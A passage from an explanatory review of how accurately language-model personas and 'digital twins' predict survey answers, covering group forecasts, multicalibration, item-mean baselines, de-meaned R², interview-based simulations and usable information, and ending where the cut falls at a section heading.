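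*Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) points out that accurate group sizes can't make up for wrong answers within the groups. Wrong group sizes can even make the overall result more accurate by offsetting other errors. This seems to have happened in a recent attempt to represent disagreement within groups.

### Attempts to improve group forecasts

#### Several perspectives per group

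*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to write several viewpoints for each group instead of one. For a given question and country, the method always divides people by age and gender, and a language model chooses whether education, religion or ethnicity also matters. The model then writes a persona for each group, along with the group's viewpoints. The researchers use token probabilities to turn each viewpoint into a distribution of answers, and average the distributions within and then across groups.

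On GlobalOpinionQA and a set of its health and environment questions, the method reduced the Jensen–Shannon distance by 8.4% to 26.4% compared with Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that averages the answers of models trained on texts from different communities. To check the group forecasts, Wu and colleagues calculated real answer shares from individual survey records, which covered about 79% of those forecasts. Using several perspectives per group instead of one reduced the average distance from 0.381 to 0.267 for groups and from 0.314 to 0.211 for countries.

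The group results show that the improvement did not come only from errors that cancel in the total, but they don't establish that the model got the differences between groups right. If every group's forecast had been too concentrated on one answer, spreading them all out would reduce the error even if the forecasts stayed identical across groups. It would be useful to test whether the method does better than a forecast that gives each group its country's real answer distribution.

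Giving every group equal weight produced slightly better national forecasts than weighting groups by size. With Qwen3-14B, the distance on GlobalOpinionQA was 0.276 with equal weights and 0.284 with population weights. If the group forecasts and sizes were right, population weights would give the exact national distribution. But the researchers found that larger groups tended to have larger errors, so equal weights helped by reducing the influence of bad forecasts. The group sizes were also approximate, because the researchers calculated them by multiplying the national shares for each attribute, as if attributes such as religion and education were unrelated.

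#### Learning a correction from real answers

Another approach is to correct the forecasts with survey data. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 92 questions from three surveys, one on science and health, one on American opinion and one on world values. They compared the models' answer distributions with about 4,500 human distributions, using OpinionQA's alignment score, expressed as a percentage.

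Adding a group description to the prompt made little difference. The five main models' average score rose from 80.1 to 81.1 when they generated percentages, and stayed at 64.0 when the researchers repeatedly sampled single answers.

The researchers then trained a regression on pairs of shares: the share a model gave an answer option and the share of people who chose it. They used 80% of the questions for training and tested the regression on questions left out of training. The correction raised the score by an average of 16.3 points, and it helped in 94.8% of the combinations of survey, model, prompt and method. Between one and ten human distributions were often enough to train the regression.

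This is a form of recalibration, so it can't separate groups that received the same forecast. The corrected scores suggest that separating groups mattered little for this measure. When the models stated percentages, the average was 86.2 with a group description and 85.1 without one.

In the comparison of world regions, the prompts did not mention the region, so all regions shared a common forecast. Correction raised the average score for Western Africa from 80.6 to 89.4 but lowered it for Northern Europe from 86.2 to 84.1, because it moved the shared forecast closer to some regions and further from others.

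The correction worked, and scores varied less after it. Kambhatla and colleagues take this as a sign that models exaggerate group differences. The evidence is indirect, because correcting overconfidence about every group would have a similar effect.

### Multicalibration

Evaluators can also require calibration inside each group. Noarov and Roth (2023), in *The Scope of Multicalibration*, call a model *multicalibrated* for a collection of groups if

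E[y | f(x) = v, x ∈ G] = v

for every forecast v and every group G in the collection. Here x is the description of a person, f(x) is the forecast, and y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". In words, among the members of any group who received a forecast of 70%, 70% must say yes. Groups may overlap, so the same person can count as a woman, a graduate and a rural resident. Ordinary calibration is the special case in which the only group is everyone. Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced the stronger condition in 2018.

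The average model is calibrated overall but not among urban residents. It forecasts that 50% of them will say yes, but 80% do. In a multicalibrated model, the average forecast for each listed group equals the share of that group who say yes. The model therefore can't flatten or exaggerate the differences between those groups, and its group forecasts add up to the right total.

The usual way to achieve this is to find a group and a forecast value where the answers don't match the forecast, shift those forecasts, and repeat. For the average model, this raises the urban forecast to 80% and lowers the rural one to 20%, which ordinary recalibration can't do. But the information about who supports the policy then comes from the survey, so the result doesn't show whether the language model had it.

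#### What it cannot guarantee

Multicalibration guarantees calibration only for the groups in the collection. Suppose young urban and old rural residents support a policy at 90%, young rural and old urban residents support it at 10%, and all four groups are the same size. Support is then 50% among the young, the old, urban residents and rural residents. A model that forecasts 50% for everyone is multicalibrated for these broader groups, even though it has no resolution. It fails only if the collection includes a combination such as "young and urban".

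Survey data often include too few people to estimate a share for every combination of group and forecast value. With 50 groups and ten forecast values, an evaluator must estimate up to 500 shares, many of them from a few people.

Disagreement on numerical scales poses a further problem. Noarov and Roth explain that a forecast of variance can't be multicalibrated on its own. Suppose a population is half urban and half rural, and every urban resident answers 5 while every rural resident answers 1. The variance within each group is 0, so 0 is the correct forecast for both. But the people who received that forecast have a combined variance of 4, so the correct forecast looks badly calibrated. Testing the mean and the variance together solves this, because it separates groups with different means before comparing their spread. Yes-or-no questions don't have this problem, because the share of "yes"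 answers determines the variance.

### Good group averages do not identify individuals

In 1950 the sociologist William Robinson warned against using correlations between areas to draw conclusions about individuals. In the 1930 US census, states with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, but immigrants were less likely to be literate than people born in the country. They had tended to settle in states where literacy was already high. Inferring individuals' traits from group data became known as the *ecological fallacy*.

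Kambhatla and colleagues use the term for assuming that everyone in a group shares the same opinion, which is the exaggerating model's error. Evaluators can make a subtler version of this mistake even when a model's group forecasts are perfect. The correct model's urban forecast doesn't show which ten of the 50 people are opponents, and about ten billion different sets of ten would give the same urban average.

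Group results can also make a weak relationship look strong. When every group forecast is right, the correlation between forecasts and group averages is 1. The correlation between forecasts and individual answers is only

r = √(difference between groups / total disagreement).

For the correct model, this is √(0.09/0.25) = 0.6. If support were 55% in the city and 45% in the countryside, perfect group forecasts would still correlate at 1 with the group averages, but at only 0.1 with people's answers.

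The European personas show this gap. The models' answers correlated at 0.59 (Gemini) and 0.55 (GPT-5-mini) with Suchecki and Florès' estimate of the average answer from people with the same attributes. They correlated at 0.28 and 0.26 with the answers of the people behind the personas. Much of this drop was unavoidable, since a regression trained on real answers reached only 0.44 with the same 31 attributes. The rest came from how the models used those attributes.

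## Predicting the person or predicting the question

When an evaluation averages over many questions, a model can score well at predicting individuals' answers without any information about those individuals. It only needs to predict which questions get high answers from nearly everyone.

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had a language model predict the scores of 1,052 US adults on five personality traits. They first used GPT-4o, but the results here come from a later rerun with Claude Opus 5.5 unless stated otherwise. When the prompt contained only a short demographic description, the correlation between a person's predicted and actual scores averaged 0.73. But the predictions were off by 0.65 points on a scale from 1 to 5, the same error as giving everyone the sample's average scores.

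The correlation can be high because it compares the five traits within one person, and most people score higher on some traits, such as agreeableness, than on others, such as neuroticism. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,058 Americans and found average scores of 4.00 for agreeableness and 2.71 for neuroticism. A forecast that gives everyone the average scores will put the traits in roughly the right order for most people.

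### The four parts of an answer

A person's answer can differ from the item mean for three reasons. The person may have a *general tendency* to give higher or lower answers than others on every question. They may also hold a view on this question that the general tendency doesn't explain, which *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) calls the *person-by-item signal*. The rest is *noise*, which changes when the same person answers the same question again.

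The table splits one hypothetical person's agreement with three statements, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Statement | Item mean | General tendency | Person-by-item signal | Noise | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public libraries are worth the money | 80 | +4 | −12 | +4 | 76 |
| The city should build more flats | 50 | +4 | +18 | −2 | 70 |
| The centre should have no cars | 20 | +4 | −6 | −2 | 16 |

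Suppose a second person differs from the item means by the same amounts in the opposite direction, answering 84, 30 and 24. Forecasting 80, 50 and 20 for both people misses by 9.3 points on average, an accuracy of 90.7 out of 100. For each person, the forecasts and answers correlate at 0.91 across the three statements. Yet both people get the same forecasts, even though they disagree by 40 points about building flats.

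Suppose a model captures each person's general tendency and the person-by-item signal exactly, but every forecast is 12 points too high. Its accuracy is 88.0, so it ranks below a forecast that ignores the person.

Ahn and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting the item mean from both the answers and the predictions. If z is person p's answer to item i, ẑ is the model's prediction and z̄ is the item mean, then

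d_pi = z_pi − z̄_i and d̂_pi = ẑ_pi − z̄_i

*de-meaned R²* = (correlation between d and d̂)²,

where the correlation covers every pair of person and item. The model that was 12 points too high has a de-meaned R² of 0.97. The item-mean forecast has no deviations left after the subtraction, so it explains none of the differences between people. (Squaring hides the direction of the correlation, so this measure can't reveal a model that has people backwards.)

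### Two verdicts on the same digital twins

In this research, a *digital twin* is a language model prompted with a detailed record of one real person. Toubia and colleagues built twins from their participants' answers to hundreds of questions about demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences. The twins then completed 17 tasks whose answers were not in the prompts, mostly classic experiments on biased reasoning. For yes-or-no questions, accuracy was the share of matching answers. For other questions, it was

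1 − |prediction − answer| / (range of possible answers).

The twins averaged 71.7% accuracy, compared with 59.2% for random guessing. Participants who repeated the tasks weeks later matched their own earlier answers with 81.7% accuracy, so the twins were about 88% as accurate as the people themselves.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same participants to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article. For each outcome, they correlated the twins' answers with the participants' own. The average correlation was 0.197.

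The two results are compatible. Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the first evaluation and added a forecast that predicts each participant's answer from the average answer of the other participants. This forecast reached 92.6% of the accuracy with which people repeat their own answers, while the twins reached 89.0%. The twins' high accuracy is therefore not evidence that they captured anything about the individuals. Peng and colleagues calculated their correlation separately for each outcome, so predicting the average answer to each question can't raise it.

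Peng and colleagues also varied how much the prompt contained about each person.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| *Random answers, no model* | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Hundreds of extra answers per person raised the correlation but left accuracy almost unchanged. The correlation is above zero even without personal information because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question. Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference between correlation and accuracy with two people of similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins based on demographics might both answer 3, while twins based on the full record might answer 3 and 5. Every prediction is one point off, so accuracy is the same,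 but only the full record puts the two people in the right order.

A correlation of 0.2 is still low. The twins' answers varied less than the participants' on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were on average closer to the answers the model gave with no personal information than to the participants' own. In an extreme case from the earlier tasks, about 45% of participants refused a hypothetical vaccine that could itself be fatal, but only 4% of the twins did, so the twins' answers could identify very few of the people who refused.

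### The item-mean baseline in four datasets

Ahn and colleagues compared models with item means on four datasets. Two were the studies by Peng and Toubia and their colleagues. The third was the 2016 American National Election Studies, for which Argyle and colleagues had released GPT-3 predictions. The fourth was SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments. The model tested there, Socrates, had been trained on 170 of those, and the comparison used the other 40.

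The baseline predicts a person's answer to an item by averaging other participants' answers to it.

| Data | Model | Model's accuracy | Item-mean baseline | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Toubia and colleagues | GPT-4.1 mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| Election survey | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | Socrates | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

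The accuracy formulas differ between datasets, so accuracy is comparable only within a row. The baseline won every time, by 1.1 to 2.9 points.

The item-mean forecast had an advantage over the models because it used other people's answers to the same question. Its purpose is to show how high a score is possible without any information about the person, not to compete fairly as a forecasting method. Evaluators rarely check how high that score is. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that support using models in place of human participants. Only six compared predictions with each participant's own answers to several questions, and none of those six reported how an item-mean forecast would have scored.

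#### Why the baseline is hard to beat

Part of the reason is that the models got the item means wrong. GPT-4.1's average answers in the 19 studies correlated with the human averages at 0.77 but were off by 8.6 points on a 100-point scale. But correct item means would not have been enough.

Suppose a model has the right mean for a question. Let σ be the standard deviation of people's answers, sσ the standard deviation of the model's predictions, and r the correlation between the two across people. The model's average squared error is

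σ²(1 + s² − 2rs).

The item-mean forecast has an error of σ², so the model beats it only if s is less than 2r. If simulated people vary as much as real ones (s = 1), the model needs a correlation above 0.5 to beat it. In the studies by Peng and colleagues, r was about 0.2 and s was typically about 0.63, which gives an error about 14% higher than the item-mean forecast's.

Moving every prediction closer to the item mean, until s is also 0.2, would make the error 4% lower than the baseline's. The models' predictions could therefore contain information about people and still lose to the baseline, because they varied far more than that information justified.

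#### Giving predictions to the wrong people

Ahn and colleagues tested whether the small de-meaned R² reflects real information. They took GPT-4.1's predictions for the 19 studies and reassigned each participant's predictions to someone else in the same study, 10,000 times. De-meaned R² was 4.44% with the correct pairing and never more than 0.036% after reassignment.

Reassigning the predictions to different people does not change comparisons of answer shares, but it reduces this measure almost to zero. The twins' predictions therefore contained some information about the particular people they represented, though this information explained less than 5% of the variation.

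### Asking people twice

A low de-meaned R² could mean that a model misses most of what makes people differ, or that people answer so erratically that there is little to predict. Asking the same people the same questions again can separate these explanations. Toubia and colleagues repeated 88 questions, and Ahn and colleagues analysed the 49 repeated items with ordered answers. The median gap between the first and second answers was about four weeks.

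Let T be the stable part of a person's deviation from the item mean, made up of the general tendency and the person-by-item signal. The two answers deviate from the mean by T + e₁ and T + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are unrelated noise with the same variance. Only T is common to both, so their correlation is

var(T) / (var(T) + var(e)).

This correlation was 0.612, which means that 61.2% of the variance in deviations was stable and 38.8% was noise. The highest de-meaned R² we can expect from any model is also 0.612. A perfect model would predict the stable part, T, and the squared correlation between T and an answer T + e is again var(T) / (var(T) + var(e)).

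GPT-4.1 mini's 5.3% is about 9% of that ceiling. A person's own earlier answer is a harder benchmark than random guessing and a more realistic one than perfect prediction. That answer is also noisy, so it explains only 0.612², or about 37%, of the variance in the later answer, and the model explained about a seventh of that.

The ceiling depends on the time between the two surveys. A real change of mind counts as noise, while people who remember and repeat their first answer make their views look more stable than they are.

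#### Where the missing information lies

Ahn and colleagues then estimated how much of each stable part the model's predictions and people's earlier answers could recover.

| | Share of variance | Recovered by GPT-4.1 mini | Recovered by the earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tendency | 6.4% | 32% | 88% |
| Person-by-item signal | 54.8% | 10% | 58% |
| Noise | 38.8% | | |

Most stable differences between people were specific to a question, so a model that learns only that someone generally gives high answers has learned very little about their opinions. The earlier answer recovered only 58% of the person-by-item signal because it was itself noisy.

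The average was 10%, but results differed greatly between topics. On ten items about the participants' own support for policies, the model recovered about a quarter of the person-by-item signal (13.4 of 55.7 percentage points). On 29 items unrelated to those policies, it recovered less than 1% (0.4 of 49.7 points). Answers to these 29 items were noisier but contained almost as much person-by-item signal, so a lack of stable views can't explain the difference.

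The likely explanation is that the personas included party and political ideology, which predict someone's views on policy well but predict little about, for example, how they judge a gamble. The election survey results fit this explanation, with a de-meaned R² of 21% for ideology and 19% for party, but only 0.05% for patriotism. However, Peng and colleagues found lower correlations for political outcomes than for others in their 19 studies, so political topics are not always easier to predict.

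The policy items are probably the most relevant to pluralistic alignment. Capturing a quarter of the signal is much better than capturing a tenth, but it still misses most of what distinguishes one person's policy views from another's.

### What longer descriptions and extra training add

On the 19 studies, GPT-4.1's de-meaned R² was 0.1% with no personal information, 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full record. Other models given the full record, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 2.2% and 3.4%. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step did not help either.

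The records contained more information than the language models used. Ahn and colleagues trained a simple regression to predict each item from the same records, using other participants' answers to that item. On people left out of the training, it reached 9.0% in the 19 studies and 15.4% in the data from Toubia and colleagues, two to three times the language models' scores. The regression had the advantage of being trained on how real people's records relate to each question, but it could not have done this well if the records were uninformative.

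#### More realistic spread, worse predictions

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, training it further on participants' earlier answers. In the new studies, the spread of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but its recovery of the person-by-item signal fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points of the variance in deviations. Recovery also fell for GPT-4.1 mini fine-tuned by Toubia and colleagues on 500 people, from 5.7 to 0.5 points on their survey.

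The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 would have looked like a clear improvement if only the spread of opinions had been measured. Its answers varied more, which made the simulated population look more like a real one, but it assigned views to the wrong people more often.

The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 also followed instructions less well, and its average error on item means rose from 8.6 to 20.3 points, so trouble with the answer format may have contributed. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a version that had to answer in a fixed format had nearly normal item means but a de-meaned R² of only 1.9%, compared with 3.1% for a similar model without fine-tuning.

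SocSci210 shows how poorly such training can carry over to new questions. One version of Socrates had a de-meaned R² of 7.6% on the experiments used in its training and 0.7% on the others. GPT-4o mini, which was not trained on any of these experiments, scored 1.5% and 1.8% on the same two sets. The two systems have different base models, so the comparison is rough, but the drop from 7.6% to 0.7% is within a single model.

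#### Personality from Facebook posts

People's own writing is another possible source of information. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (November 2026) gave four models a person's Facebook posts and had them complete a 60-question personality test as that person. They compared the results with two baselines, one based on the distribution of personality scores in the general population and the other on the model's own answers without any posts.

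The posts did not consistently improve the predictions, and adding more text did not steadily reduce the error. The models did better for people near the middle of a trait than for people at the extremes, where the predictions often stayed close to the average or were accurate at only one end. Peng and colleagues similarly found that twins were more accurate for political moderates. Predictions near the average will always look best for average people, so an evaluator should check separately how well a model predicts people with unusual answers.

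Di Cursi and colleagues also replaced the posts with the person's actual trait scores. GPT-4 then gave the answers most consistent with the profile, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. It could therefore fill in a questionnaire to match a profile it was given, so at least part of its difficulty was in inferring personality from the posts. The four models (GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral) are old, and Facebook posts may contain little evidence about personality, so better models or more revealing text could give different results.

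### Two-hour interviews

Park and colleagues make the best case that richer histories help. An AI interviewer talked to each of their 1,052 participants for about two hours about their life, work, health, politics and values. Participants also took the General Social Survey twice, two weeks apart. Simulations built from these interviews then predicted each person's answers to 150 of the survey's questions. Park and colleagues had excluded 27 others because they were nearly the same as questions in the interview.

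The first version of the paper reported a *normalised accuracy* of 85% for interview-based simulations. This is the share of a person's answers that the simulation matches, divided by the share that the person repeats two weeks later. The latest version gives plain accuracy in its main text and normalised accuracy only in its supplement. Normalised accuracy is now 88% with interviews, and 92% when the prompt also includes the person's answers to other survey questions.

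As with the digital twins, a forecast that ignores the person does well. Always choosing the sample's most common answer matches 59.3% of answers, a normalised accuracy of about 75%. The last column of the table shows how far each method gets from that baseline towards the participants' own consistency.

| Prediction based on | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Progress from baseline to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
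| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 77% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 88% | 50% |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| *Person's answers two weeks later* | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The interviews clearly helped, closing half the gap in accuracy between guessing the most common answer and the retest, while demographics barely improved on that guess. Normalised accuracy still makes demographics look almost as good as an interview, at 77% and 88% respectively.

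A normalised accuracy of 100% would not mean perfect prediction either. Suppose someone gives the same answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time. Their answers on two occasions would match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that always predicts their usual answer would be right 90% of the time, so its normalised accuracy would be 90% / 82%, or about 110%.

Park and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the simulations captured individuals. For 200 participants, they compared each simulation with the real person and with a generic simulation that had no personal information. Simulations based on demographics agreed with the generic one 75% of the time and with the person 61% of the time. Simulations based on interviews and surveys agreed with the generic one 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. By contrast, Peng and colleagues found that even twins built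 from full records were closer to the generic model than to the real people.

#### Why these histories helped more

The interviews and survey answers were often directly relevant to the questions. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the transcripts and found that they stated a person's answer to about 10% of the questions, and stated or implied it for 41%. For example, one participant said they distrusted banks and preferred credit unions, which makes a low rating for confidence in banks easy to predict. The survey prompts left out the question to be predicted but kept closely related ones. A simulation predicting someone's view of sex before marriage was given their view of sex between teenagers.

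This fits Ahn and colleagues' account, in which a persona can reveal the person-by-item signal only if it contains something relevant to the item. But even on questions where the transcript neither stated nor clearly implied the answer, interview-based simulations were still 5 percentage points more accurate than those based on demographics.

Longer histories did not improve predictions of behaviour in economic games, where participants decided how to share or invest real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and surveys. Predicting the sample's average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and participants' own later choices differed from their original ones by 0.21. Participants never said in the transcripts how they would play, and Claude Opus 5.5 found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases.

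Training can improve predictions made from a rich history when it includes the questions the model will have to predict. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on other participants' histories and their answers to the same questions. Accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2%. With demographics in place of the histories, the fine-tuned model reached only 62.2%. The GPT-4.1 twins that Peng and colleagues fine-tuned got worse, but their training questions differed from the test questions, which may explain the different result.

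Three of the study's authors have founded a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, although the study's design and first analyses predate the company. The approach is expensive, since participants received $60 for the interview and first survey. It is better suited to a panel that will answer many related questions than to a single poll.

### Newer models and other kinds of question

Ahn and colleagues' results cover only questions with ordered answers, because deviations from an average are meaningless for a choice such as religion. This left 133 of 160 items from the 19 studies and 49 of 126 from the survey by Toubia and colleagues. Including all 126, which makes the measure less meaningful, raised de-meaned R² only from 5.3% to 6.2%. The predictions were also single answers. Probability forecasts would allow measures based on the logarithmic score, which can show how much a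 description of a person adds to a forecast even when the most likely answer stays the same.

A more serious limitation is that the main results come from GPT-3, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and a fine-tuned model with 14 billion parameters, all well behind the best models of late 2026.

Park and colleagues' results allow a comparison of two generations of models on the same people and questions. GPT-4o's accuracy was 56.2% with demographics and 68.3% with interviews and surveys, while Claude Opus 5.5 reached 60.4% and 72.8%. The newer model was more than four points better in both cases, but the gain from using interviews and surveys instead of demographics hardly changed, going from 12.1 points to 12.4. Most of the progress therefore seems to have come from better predictions of how people in general, or people of a certain age and party, answer each question. With demographics, GPT-4o was less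 accurate than predicting the most common answer to each question, and Claude Opus 5.5 was slightly more accurate.

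## How much a description of a person tells a model

A description can improve a forecast without changing the most likely answer. For example, a model's forecast of someone's support might fall from 90% to 60% when the description adds that they live in the countryside. Its best guess is still "yes", so its accuracy stays the same, but its logarithmic score changes. Machine learning researchers call the average of this score the model's *loss*.

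### Usable information

The *usable information* in a description is the amount by which the loss falls when a model receives it. A researcher trains one model to predict answers with the description and another to predict them without it, then compares their losses on people left out of the training:

usable information = loss without the description − loss with it.

In the survey of urban and rural residents, the average model has a loss of 1 bit and the correct model has a loss of 0.72 bits, so the region provides 0.28 bits of usable information. This equals the correct model's resolution, because neither model has any calibration error. The geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to people's actual answers is 50% for the average model and 61% for the correct model.

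*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea because mutual information, the standard measure, assumes unlimited computing power. For example, someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt an intercepted message, so the encrypted text has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does. An ordinary reader would learn almost nothing from the encrypted text.

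Their definition therefore names a set of models, V. If Y is the answer, D the description and ∅ no description, then

H_V(Y | D) = the lowest expected loss of any model in V that receives D

I_V(D → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | D).

If V contains every possible model, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with normal errors of a fixed size, it is proportional to R². Usable information can't be negative, because Xu and colleagues require that a model in V can ignore the description. But an estimate of it can be negative if the trained model learns patterns in the descriptions that don't hold for new people.

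### The question, the group and the person

A model's loss can fall in stages as it receives the question (Q), the person's group (G) and some further fact about the person (P). The *chain rule* states that the falls add up:

I(Q, G, P → Y) = I(Q → Y) + I(G → Y | Q) + I(P → Y | Q, G),

where the bar means "given what the model already has". Each term is the difference between two successive losses, so the intermediate losses cancel:

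[H(Y) − H(Y|Q)] + [H(Y|Q) − H(Y|Q,G)] + [H(Y|Q,G) − H(Y|Q,G,P)] = H(Y) − H(Y|Q,G,P).

Suppose the survey has a second question, to which 90% of every group answer yes. Suppose also that the model can learn whether someone owns a car. As before, support for the policy is 100% among urban residents without a car and 60% among those with one. Among rural residents, it is 0% for those without a car and 40% for those with one.

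| What the model has | Loss in bits | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.881 | |
| The question | 0.734 | 0.147 |
| The question and region | 0.595 | 0.139 |
| The question, region and car ownership | 0.477 | 0.118 |

More than a third of the total fall of 0.404 bits comes from the question alone. A fair test of a description should therefore use a model that already has the question as its baseline.

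How much information each attribute adds depends on the order in which the model gets them. On the policy question, car ownership alone adds none, since exactly half of the owners and half of the non-owners support the policy. Once the model has the region, car ownership adds 0.24 bits. If the model gets car ownership first, the region adds 0.51 bits instead of the 0.28 it adds alone.

For this reason, *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) advises against scoring two sources of information separately and subtracting one score from the other. The paper studies the internal layers of language models, but the same problem arises with surveys. Subtraction makes car ownership look 0.28 bits worse than region, while comparing region alone with region and car ownership together shows that car ownership is worth adding.

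Two descriptions of a person can also give a model some of the same information. *ExpertIVS* (2026) gave simulated respondents both demographics and written accounts of their values, and removing the demographics lowered accuracy only from 90.78% to 90.54%. Demographics might still be useful without the written accounts.

### Value profiles

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, measured the usable information in different descriptions of the same people. They compared four conditions: no information, demographics, a sample of the person's past ratings, and a *value profile*, which is a short text about the person's values that a language model writes after reading those ratings. A profile might mention a high tolerance for offensive language.

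| Dataset | What people judged | Raters | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA (one poll) | US opinion questions | 10,000 | 731,000 |
| Hate speech | Online comments | 864 | 37,000 |
| DICES | Toxicity in chatbot conversations | 160 | 65,000 |
| ValuePrism | Moral questions | 4,500 | 199,000 |
| Habermas | UK opinion questions | 259 | 3,100 |
| PRISM | Chatbot answers | 1,400 | 8,000 |

The "raters" in ValuePrism are values, rights and duties, so its results don't concern real people's disagreements. It also has no demographics.

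The researchers trained on half of the raters and tested on the other half, and repeated this with five random splits. They also divided each person's ratings in two, using one part for the examples or the value profile and having the model predict the other. For each kind of description, they trained a separate copy of Gemma 2, an open model with nine billion parameters. They trained another copy to predict ratings with no description, because a copy trained with descriptions might do badly without them just because the prompt looked unfamiliar, which would make the descriptions seem more informative than they are.

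Past ratings lowered the loss most on the four large datasets. Value profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro came next and also lowered it significantly on all four. Demographics usually added little, except on OpinionQA, where political affiliation was highly predictive and value profiles did no better than demographics. Results for the two small datasets, Habermas and PRISM, were too noisy for close comparisons.

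Because each profile came from the same ratings as the examples, Sorensen and colleagues could calculate how much information survived the summary:

share preserved = usable information in the profile / usable information in the past ratings.

On all four large datasets, a description of a person gave Gemma 2 over 70% of the information it could learn from that person's past ratings. What it could learn from those ratings may itself be a small part of what makes people differ.

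One advantage of a profile is that people can read and correct it. To check that the text affected the forecasts sensibly, the researchers asked Gemini to match two profiles with their two forecasts. It was right 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. The test used the profiles whose forecasts differed most, so typical pairs would be harder to match.

#### A few profiles for everyone

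Sorensen and colleagues then tested whether a few profiles could replace thousands. They selected two, four or eight profiles from 100 candidates and assigned each person the one that best predicted their past ratings. Two profiles preserved 60% of the usable information on DICES and 51% on OpinionQA. Eight did about as well on both datasets as giving each person their own profile. On hate speech and ValuePrism, a few profiles preserved much less, though still at least 20%.

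The two OpinionQA clusters were largely liberals and conservatives, although the model that wrote the profiles was given no demographic information. On DICES, the clusters differed mainly in how sensitive people were to offensive language, and every recorded demographic group was split between them. An evaluation on DICES that compared forecasts only by age or country would miss this division.

The clusters also predicted ratings better than the best single demographic attribute with at least as many groups. But the cluster predictions used more information, because assigning someone to a cluster requires some of their past ratings and assigning them to a demographic group does not.

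The most useful evidence about a person is often the evidence most closely related to the question. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) predicted Reddit users' verdicts from things they had written about themselves. Demographic statements were more useful than other kinds of self-disclosure, but five of the user's comments on similar topics worked better than either demographic statements or many or all of the user's posts.

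### Better calibration can look like information

A lower loss doesn't always mean that a model is better at telling people apart. Let R₀ and C₀ be the resolution and calibration error without a description, and R₁ and C₁ the values with one. Uncertainty is the same in both cases, so

fall in loss = (R₁ − R₀) + (C₀ − C₁).

Suppose a model forecasts 70% support for everyone when true support is 50%. Its loss is 1.13 bits. If adding a description changes the forecast to 50% for everyone, the loss falls by 0.13 bits even though the model still doesn't distinguish between people. Conversely, the exaggerating model, with forecasts of 99% and 1%, has more resolution than the average model but a higher loss.

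Training a separate model for each condition reduces this problem because training also tends to correct calibration. Sorensen and colleagues' trained models were well calibrated. Most persona studies instead add a description to an existing model's prompt, so they lack this correction.

*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts for predicting the survey answers of 500 members of a Dutch panel. GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of people's answers when given only the question, and 53.1% when also given background facts, a summary of the person's past answers and the past answers most related to the question. Its overall distribution of answers improved much more, with its distance from the panel's distribution falling from 0.530 to 0.306 (0 is a perfect match). This is probably partly because a model asked the same question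 500 times with no description tends to repeat the same answer, and almost any set of descriptions would add variety.

Researchers can test how much a model learns from a person's description by replacing it with someone else's. *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) reports such a test with respondents from a Pew survey and the International Social Survey Programme. When the prompt contained no earlier answers, adding the person's own 15-part demographic profile brought the model's overall answer shares 8 to 10 percentage points closer to the real ones. Adding a random respondent's profile did the same. But on the Pew survey, the correct profiles reproduced 40% of the real differences between groups, while the random ones reproduced about 1%.

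The gap in loss between correct and shuffled descriptions can overstate the usable information in a description, because a wrong description can be worse than none. Shuffling the correct model's forecasts among urban and rural residents gives a loss of 1.32 bits, 0.60 more than with the right forecasts, but knowing the region provides only 0.28 bits of information. It is better to split the score into its components in both conditions and compare the resolution.

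### Missing information and unused information

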